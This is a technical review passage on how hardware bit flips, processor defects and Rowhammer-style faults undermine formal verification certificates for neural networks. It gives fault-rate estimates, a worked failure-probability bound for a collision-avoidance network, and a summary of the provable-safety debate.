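A monitor that only reads activations leaves the certificate valid, but the absence of an alarm does not prove the weights are intact. BARE-AI's repair step changes the network, because it resets unusual weights in suspect layers to the layer's average. This raised the accuracy of a damaged ResNet-18 from 0.1% to 67.4%, close to the original 69.8%, but nobody has verified the resulting weights. After a false alarm, the same step could alter correct weights. To restore the certificate, the device has to reload the exact verified weights.

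### Gaps that remain

A device that checks its weights every ten minutes may use corrupted ones for up to ten minutes. Checking them at each use shortens this time. For the stored intermediate results of language models, *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes recomputing a hash at every access and discarding any block that fails. The first hash must be computed from correct data, because later checks will accept any flip that occurred before it. The check also misses flips that occur afterward in an on-chip buffer.

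The checker can fail as well. BARE-AI's monitor uses on-chip memory, which Rowhammer does not affect, though radiation can still flip bits there. Rahaman and colleagues suggest running three copies of its classifier and taking a majority vote. False alarms are noticeable, but a checker that has stopped raising alarms may go unnoticed unless the system regularly tests it with a known error.

Hashing the weights does not detect faults in program code. Yan and colleagues reversed each of 154,554 conditional jumps in a numerical library, one at a time. Of these changes, 85 lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 and 148 caused crashes or timeouts. A hash of the code could detect lasting changes to it.

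Detecting arithmetic faults requires checking the computation itself. For a layer that multiplies inputs x by a weight matrix W, the sum of the outputs must equal the column sums of W multiplied by x. In exact integer arithmetic, comparing the two detects any single wrong output. In floating-point arithmetic, the comparison must allow a tolerance for rounding, and an error within that tolerance can still matter if the certificate's margin is small.

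After detecting a fault, the device can reload the weights, check them again and repeat the computation. *Crossfire* includes such a check after it reconstructs damaged weights. If a memory cell is permanently stuck, reloading will not help, and the device has to store that weight elsewhere. The device also needs a safe way to act while it recovers, which none of these checks provides.

### Protecting only the parameters that a verifier could not clear

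BFAVerifier can prove that flips in most parameters are harmless, which suggests protecting only the rest. If the protection never fails, a single faulty parameter must be one whose flips were proved harmless, so the property still holds. Parameters that the verifier timed out on also go on the protected list, which makes it longer but keeps the argument sound.

The list can be short. The collision-avoidance property with the most undecided parameters has about 270 after the first stage, and two spare copies of them take up only 540 bytes.

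However, the argument covers only one faulty parameter at a time. Two flips that are harmless separately may be harmful together. In one SANAI test of selective protection, the code corrected every flip in the protected 10% of a ResNet-18, but the attack's other flips still reduced its ImageNet accuracy to 1.5%.

The list of weights to protect also depends on the certified region. In the four-bit network, two of the eight weights need protection when the inputs can differ from (1, 1) by up to 0.1. At 0.3, the weight from x₂ to hidden unit 1 also needs protection because of the sign flip described earlier. If a tie counts as a failure, so does a fourth weight. A network with several certificates needs protection for every weight that appears on any of their lists.

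For a collision-avoidance system, engineers can fix the input regions in advance and compute this list once. An image classifier is harder to protect because each new image has its own region, and parameters found not to be critical for 20 test images may be critical for the next one. *LEAN* shows a similar effect. Its list of sensitive weights came from images of all classes, and protecting those weights barely hindered an attack on single ImageNet classes in a ResNet-18. The attack still succeeded 92% of the time.

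Selective protection also saves little memory in the networks for which a verifier can currently list the bits to protect. An 8-bit collision-avoidance network takes about 13 kilobytes, so a device could keep two spare copies in about 26 kilobytes. Protecting the whole network would also cover combinations of flips and would not depend on the certified region.

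## Fault rates in service and the combined safety claim

The protection a verified network needs depends on how often its hardware fails in ordinary use. Reliability engineers count failures per billion hours of operation, and usually per megabit for memory. Many published figures don't fit this unit because they are counts of faulty machines or interrupted jobs rather than wrong bits.

### Faulty processors in data centres

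Meta, then called Facebook, started investigating silent data corruption in its data centres in 2018. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) describe tests on hundreds of thousands of machines that found hundreds of processors giving wrong results without warning. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on data storage, puts Meta's rate at about one machine in 1,000.

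One of these processors caused a program to lose files. The program calculated the size of each compressed file and skipped any file with a size of zero. On core 59, the power function used in that step returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1^53, which should be 156, although it correctly returned 142 for 1.1^52. The machine's logs showed no error, and the core gave the same wrong answers whenever it received the same inputs.

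A defect of this kind is reproducible, unlike the random bit flips caused by radiation. Dixit and colleagues list design flaws, manufacturing variation, ageing and wear among the possible causes. They found that silent corruption is orders of magnitude more common than radiation-based models predict, partly because error correction protects memory much better than it protects a processor's calculating circuits.

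The count of faulty processors omits defects that the tests didn't trigger and doesn't show how often a faulty processor errs. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, measured error frequency on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed such tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran the same language model training on both. Their compiler fixed the order of operations, so any difference came from a hardware fault. After each block of the model, they overwrote the faulty machine's output with the correct one to stop errors from accumulating.

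Three of the 15 machines made no errors in this test. One got 2.9% of the values in its attention blocks wrong, and another got about six in every 100 billion wrong. Errors often came in bursts, with long error-free periods between them. Some of the machines had passed earlier tests and started failing only after use in training, so passing a test at installation doesn't guarantee that a machine will keep computing correctly.

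Defects like these corrupt the arithmetic and leave the stored weights intact. BFAVerifier's proofs don't cover them, and hashing the weights doesn't detect them.

### Errors during large training runs

Ma and colleagues cite figures from two large training runs. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta's run used 16,384 GPUs for a total of about 21.2 million GPU-hours, so the rate was about 280 interruptions per billion GPU-hours. Google's estimate can't be converted to a comparable rate without the number of chips.

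Meta's six cases include only corruption that somebody noticed, and some errors are hard to notice in training. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that faults can cause a brief spike in the training loss or a lasting change in the parameters. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that the largest immediate error is not necessarily the most harmful, since some errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates.

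Corruption during training doesn't void a certificate, because the verifier runs afterwards on whatever weights training produced. Faults in service are more serious for the certificate, since a deployed network receives no further updates that could gradually correct a wrong weight.

Altenbernd and colleagues limited the damage by repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious. Repeating a calculation works against a transient fault, but core 59 would have produced the same wrong result again. A device has to repeat the calculation on different hardware to catch a reproducible defect.

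### Memory errors and radiation

Memory failures caused 17% of the 419 unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*. That is about 71 interruptions, or 3,400 per billion GPU-hours. Each GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the rate is about 0.005 interruptions per billion hours per megabit. The rate of bit flips must be higher, because error correction repairs most flips without interrupting the job.

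Field studies of memory can have the same gap. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) covers one company's data centres and excludes silent data corruption, the kind of failure that matters most for a certificate.

Researchers can measure the flip rate directly by placing a chip in a neutron beam and counting errors. Dividing the errors by the number of neutrons per square centimetre gives the chip's sensitivity, and multiplying that by the natural neutron flux gives a failure rate. Suppose a chip makes 100 errors after 10^11 neutrons per square centimetre. At a typical sea-level flux of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, it would fail about 13 times per billion hours.

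For SRAM, the fast memory inside chips, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite a probability of 1.33 × 10^−24 that a bit flips in one nanosecond under natural radiation at ground level. This equals about 4,800 flips per megabit per billion hours.

The paper also cites an estimate that a network with more than 10 million parameters has a 10% chance of at least one bit flip in a month. With 32-bit parameters, that implies at most about 450 flips per billion hours per megabit. Two figures in the paper differ by a factor of more than ten, so any calculation based on one of them is at least that uncertain.

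| What was counted | Rate | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty processors at Meta | About 1 machine in 1,000 | Defects the tests missed, and how often a faulty processor errs |
| Llama 3 interruptions from silent corruption | About 280 per billion GPU-hours | Corruption that nobody noticed |
| Llama 3 interruptions from memory failures | About 3,400 per billion GPU-hours | Flips that error correction repaired, and silent errors |
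| SRAM flips from neutrons | About 4,800 per billion hours per megabit | Defects, ageing, attacks and other kinds of radiation |

The table does not list the rate of undetected flips in the weights of a deployed network, so an engineer has to estimate it from the raw flip rate and the share of flips that the device's protection misses.

### Adding up the ways a property can fail

Suppose a verifier has proved a property, and the device will run for a stated period, such as a year. If the proof is correct and no undetected fault occurs, the device computes the verified network and the property holds. A violation therefore requires a wrong proof or at least one harmful undetected fault. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, so

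P(violation) ≤ P(proof wrong) + Σ P(undetected fault of type i) × P(violation, given that fault).

The Σ adds up the products for all fault types, such as a single bit flip in a weight or a defective multiplier. The inequality holds even if some faults tend to occur together, as long as combinations of faults have their own terms. The first term also has to include any failure of the proof to account for the device's rounding.

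A violation here means that the network gives a wrong output for at least one input in the certified region. The device may never receive that input, so the chance of a wrong output in service can be much lower than the bound.

Geissler and colleagues used a similar sum over fault types in their safety case, treating the fault rate as a fixed property of the hardware. In their ResNet-50, a random flip in the sign or exponent of a weight made a correct answer wrong 1.8% of the time. They saw no wrong answers from flips in the fraction bits, so the figure for a random flip anywhere in a 32-bit weight would be about 0.5%. This is the chance of an error on one image, but the bound requires the chance of an error anywhere in a region, which can only be higher.

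### A worked example

An 8-bit collision-avoidance network with 13,305 parameters has 106,440 parameter bits, or about 0.106 megabits. The table compares an assumed rate of 100 flips per billion hours per megabit with the neutron rate for SRAM. It also assumes that 1% of flips violate the property.

| Quantity | At 100 | At 4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Flips per hour | 1.1 × 10^−8 | 5.1 × 10^−7 |
| Violations per hour | 1.1 × 10^−10 | 5.1 × 10^−9 |
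| Chance of a violation in a year without reloading | 9.3 × 10^−7 | 4.5 × 10^−5 |
| Violations per hour if error correction removes 99.9% of flips | 1.1 × 10^−13 | 5.1 × 10^−12 |

The last row uses the thousandfold reduction that Dixit and colleagues cite for SRAM with error correction.

The assumed 1% is plausible for this kind of network. BFAVerifier's first stage left between 0.1% and 2% of the parameters unproven, depending on the property. Even if every bit of those parameters were critical, the critical share would be at most 2%.

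These rates are for ground level, but a collision-avoidance network runs on aircraft, and the neutron flux at airliner altitudes is a few hundred times as high. A 300-fold increase would raise the neutron-based estimate without error correction from 5.1 × 10^−9 to about 1.5 × 10^−6 violations per hour. Aviation rules commonly require catastrophic failures to be rarer than about 10^−9 per flight hour. A violated property does not necessarily cause a catastrophe, but this network would clearly need error correction.

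A flipped weight stays wrong until the device reloads it, so the chance that the network is damaged at a given moment depends on both the hourly rate and the time between reloads. If the device reloads its weights every T hours, that chance is on average about the hourly rate times T/2. At 5.1 × 10^−9 violations per hour, it is 2.2 × 10^−5 with yearly reloading and 6.1 × 10^−8 with daily reloading.

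Larger models have more bits and therefore more flips. A billion 16-bit weights take up 16,000 megabits, and at the assumed rate of 100 flips per megabit per billion hours, they would suffer about 1.6 × 10^−3 flips per hour, or one every 26 days. The SRAM rate doesn't apply here, because a model of this size is normally stored in DRAM. There is also no certificate for such a model, and so no critical share to multiply by the flip rate.

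For the small network, processor defects may be a greater risk than memory flips. If one processor in 1,000 is defective, as at Meta, and more than about one in 22 of those defects breaks the property, processor defects contribute more risk than the 4.5 × 10^−5 from a year of memory flips. Nobody has measured what share of defects breaks a verified network's properties, and aircraft computers may have a different defect rate from Meta's servers.

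It is also hard to show that the chance of a wrong proof is small. The winning tool in the 2026 verification competition issued 1,982 proofs. Even if all of them were correct, that would show only that the error rate is below about 0.15% at 95% confidence, and this bound is over 30 times the memory term. A separate program that checks the proof could reduce this term. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that a checker for general mathematical proofs can be as short as 300 lines of code. The checker should run on more than one machine, since a defective processor could accept a false proof.

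### Estimating the critical share from samples

If a network is too large for BFAVerifier to check completely, engineers can estimate the critical share by flipping random bits. If a share c of all flips is critical, the chance that N random flips are all harmless is

(1 − c)^N.

This is below 5% when c is greater than about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if N random flips cause no violation, c is at most about 3/N at 95% confidence. For example, 300 harmless flips limit the critical share to about 1%, and 3,000 limit it to about 0.1%. If exactly one flip causes a violation, the limit rises to about 4.7/N.

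To show that the small network stays below 10^−9 violations per hour at the neutron rate, an engineer would need c to be below 0.2%, which would take about 1,500 tested flips, all harmless. The network has only 106,440 bits, so testing all of them would be better. Meeting the same target for the model with a billion weights would take about 4.8 million tested flips, again all harmless.

Each trial has to run a verifier over the whole certified region, and a trial in which the verifier returns "unknown" can't count as harmless. The sampled faults also have to match those the hardware produces. Geissler and colleagues, for example, concentrated on nine of the 32 bits in each weight, so their 1.8% doesn't apply to a random bit.

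The calculated limit also has only 95% confidence, so the true share is higher than the limit in up to 5% of such experiments. BFAVerifier's limits don't have this weakness, because they come from proofs.

### When the estimates are wrong

The critical share is useful only for random faults. An attacker who can choose which bit to flip needs only one critical bit, and BFAVerifier found counterexamples in most of the collision-avoidance tasks. For such an attacker, the last factor in the bound is close to 1, and the remaining factor is the chance that the attack reaches the right bit undetected. No fleet study measures that chance, and past attacks don't predict it well. GPUThor produced far more flips than GPUHammer had a year earlier.

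Faults also cluster, but Bacellar and colleagues' formula for average damage assumes that bits flip independently, which they call a first-order approximation. They note that real memory can have stuck cells, bursts of errors and failures of a whole word line, the wire that activates a row of cells. A 13-kilobyte network may occupy only a couple of rows, so one word-line failure could corrupt much of it. The critical share for single flips does not account for such a failure, so the sum needs a separate term for it.

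A CERN storage study, described in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, shows how much the clustering of errors can matter. Over six months, the researchers wrote about 97 petabytes of data and found 128 megabytes corrupted, or about 1.2 bytes per billion. If the corrupted bytes were spread evenly, a 13-kilobyte file of weights would have about a 1.6 × 10^−5 chance of containing one. But the study found only 500 errors, which would average 256 kilobytes each if they account for all the damage. The chance that one of these errors overlaps the file is about 1.4 × 10^−9, but an overlap would usually destroy the whole file.

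Clustering also makes backup copies less useful. Suppose a computation has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in a given hour, averaged over all machines. If faults were independent, two copies would both fail in the same hour with a probability of 10^−12. If all the faults occur on one machine in 1,000, each copy on such a machine fails with a probability of 10^−3, and two copies on the same machine both fail with a probability of 10^−6. Averaged over all machines, that is 10^−9, which is 1,000 times the independent estimate.

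Like the list of weights to protect, the critical share also changes with the certified region. In the four-bit network, it rises from 6% to 9% of the weight bits when the region's radius grows from 0.1 to 0.3. A share measured on some images is therefore only an estimate of the share for another image.

### The dispute over provable safety

Researchers who want mathematical guarantees for advanced AI and their critics have debated the same gap between a proof and a physical machine. Tegmark and Omohundro consider provable safety the only path to AI that humans can reliably control. Their plan includes "provably compliant hardware", physical devices that provably meet a formal specification.

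They present this as a research goal. They write that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, so a key challenge is to bound the errors in that approximation. A memory chip, for example, is approximated as a list of bits that change only when a program writes them, and a bit flip is an error in that approximation. They also want proofs that sensors would detect every physically possible attack on a device, so that the device could erase its secret keys. They acknowledge that an attacker could trigger such a defence to disable the device. They also aim to extend von Neumann's work on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, which assumed random failures, to cover deliberate attacks.

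Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose checking an AI system against a world model, a mathematical description of its environment. They cite Rowhammer research as evidence that attackers have already broken formally verified systems through the hardware. As a remedy, they repeat Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion to build up from simple sensors, memory devices and processors that have physics-based proofs and are guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists chains of verification "from the hardware level upward" as a research direction.

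Dalrymple and colleagues don't require the world model to be certainly right. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

In the worked example, the model's assumption is that memory holds the verified weights. At the neutron rate, this assumption has about a 5.1 × 10^−7 chance of failing per hour, so the formula gives a probability of at least 99.55% for a year. The combined bound gives a smaller chance of failure from memory flips, 0.0045% instead of 0.45%, because it counts only the 1% of flips that violate the property.

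Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. A verification tool guaranteed that certain internal bugs would not make the software fail, but the guarantee didn't cover a short circuit or a defective transistor in the lander's computer. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

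Dickson also asks how anyone could know that their machine matches the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and a complete inspection might require taking it apart. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need "intensive, continuous physical inspections". Hashing the weights is an inspection of this kind that takes little compute, but no comparable check exists for every transistor in a processor. Core 59 was assumed to be healthy until engineers traced the missing files to it.

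Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's post. He agreed that "we can't prevent physical failures", but argued that engineers can accurately bound their probability, limit the damage and make it harder for attackers to cause them. For Rowhammer, he would ideally use chips that provably behave as their digital model assumes. Since many vulnerable chips are already in use, he proposed using a formal model of the electrical effect to identify every dangerous pattern of memory access. AI could then rewrite programs so that they provably never produce those patterns. This would protect a network only if every program sharing its memory had been rewritten.

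Another commenter answered that the result depends on what the model includes. A circuit diagram doesn't include power supply failures, so a proof based on it can't rule them out. At most, engineers could prove a modelled power supply safe against a list of modelled threats. The same limit applies to the fault models used in verification, so a network proved safe against any single-bit flip in its weights can still fail if a word line breaks.

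One of the commenters cited a 2015 formal verification of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, as proof that the technology is mature. Another noted that the verification's model assumes aircraft have no mechanical problems and respond correctly to the system's decisions.

Researchers also disagree about whether probabilities are good enough. Martinez Suñé objected that the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues requires a quantified bound on failure, not a failure rate of zero. Dickson replied that the most interesting applications involve adversaries, so they would need certainty or something very close to it. Omohundro also thinks statistical testing can bound errors when the tests resemble actual use, but not when an attacker searches for rare cases.

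For random faults in a small network, the worked example supports Martinez Suñé, since a bound can be useful without being zero. The example's weakness is that its fault rates are uncertain. Dickson's objection is stronger for deliberate attacks, because nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that an attack succeeds. A proof that covers every possible flip doesn't need such a figure, but only for attacks within its fault model.

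Supporters answered some of these criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A critic commented there that run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but "would be entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This objection would hold if the guarantee also covered the hardware, but a certificate for a neural network covers only the intact weights. Monitoring lowers a different term in the bound, the chance that a fault goes undetected.
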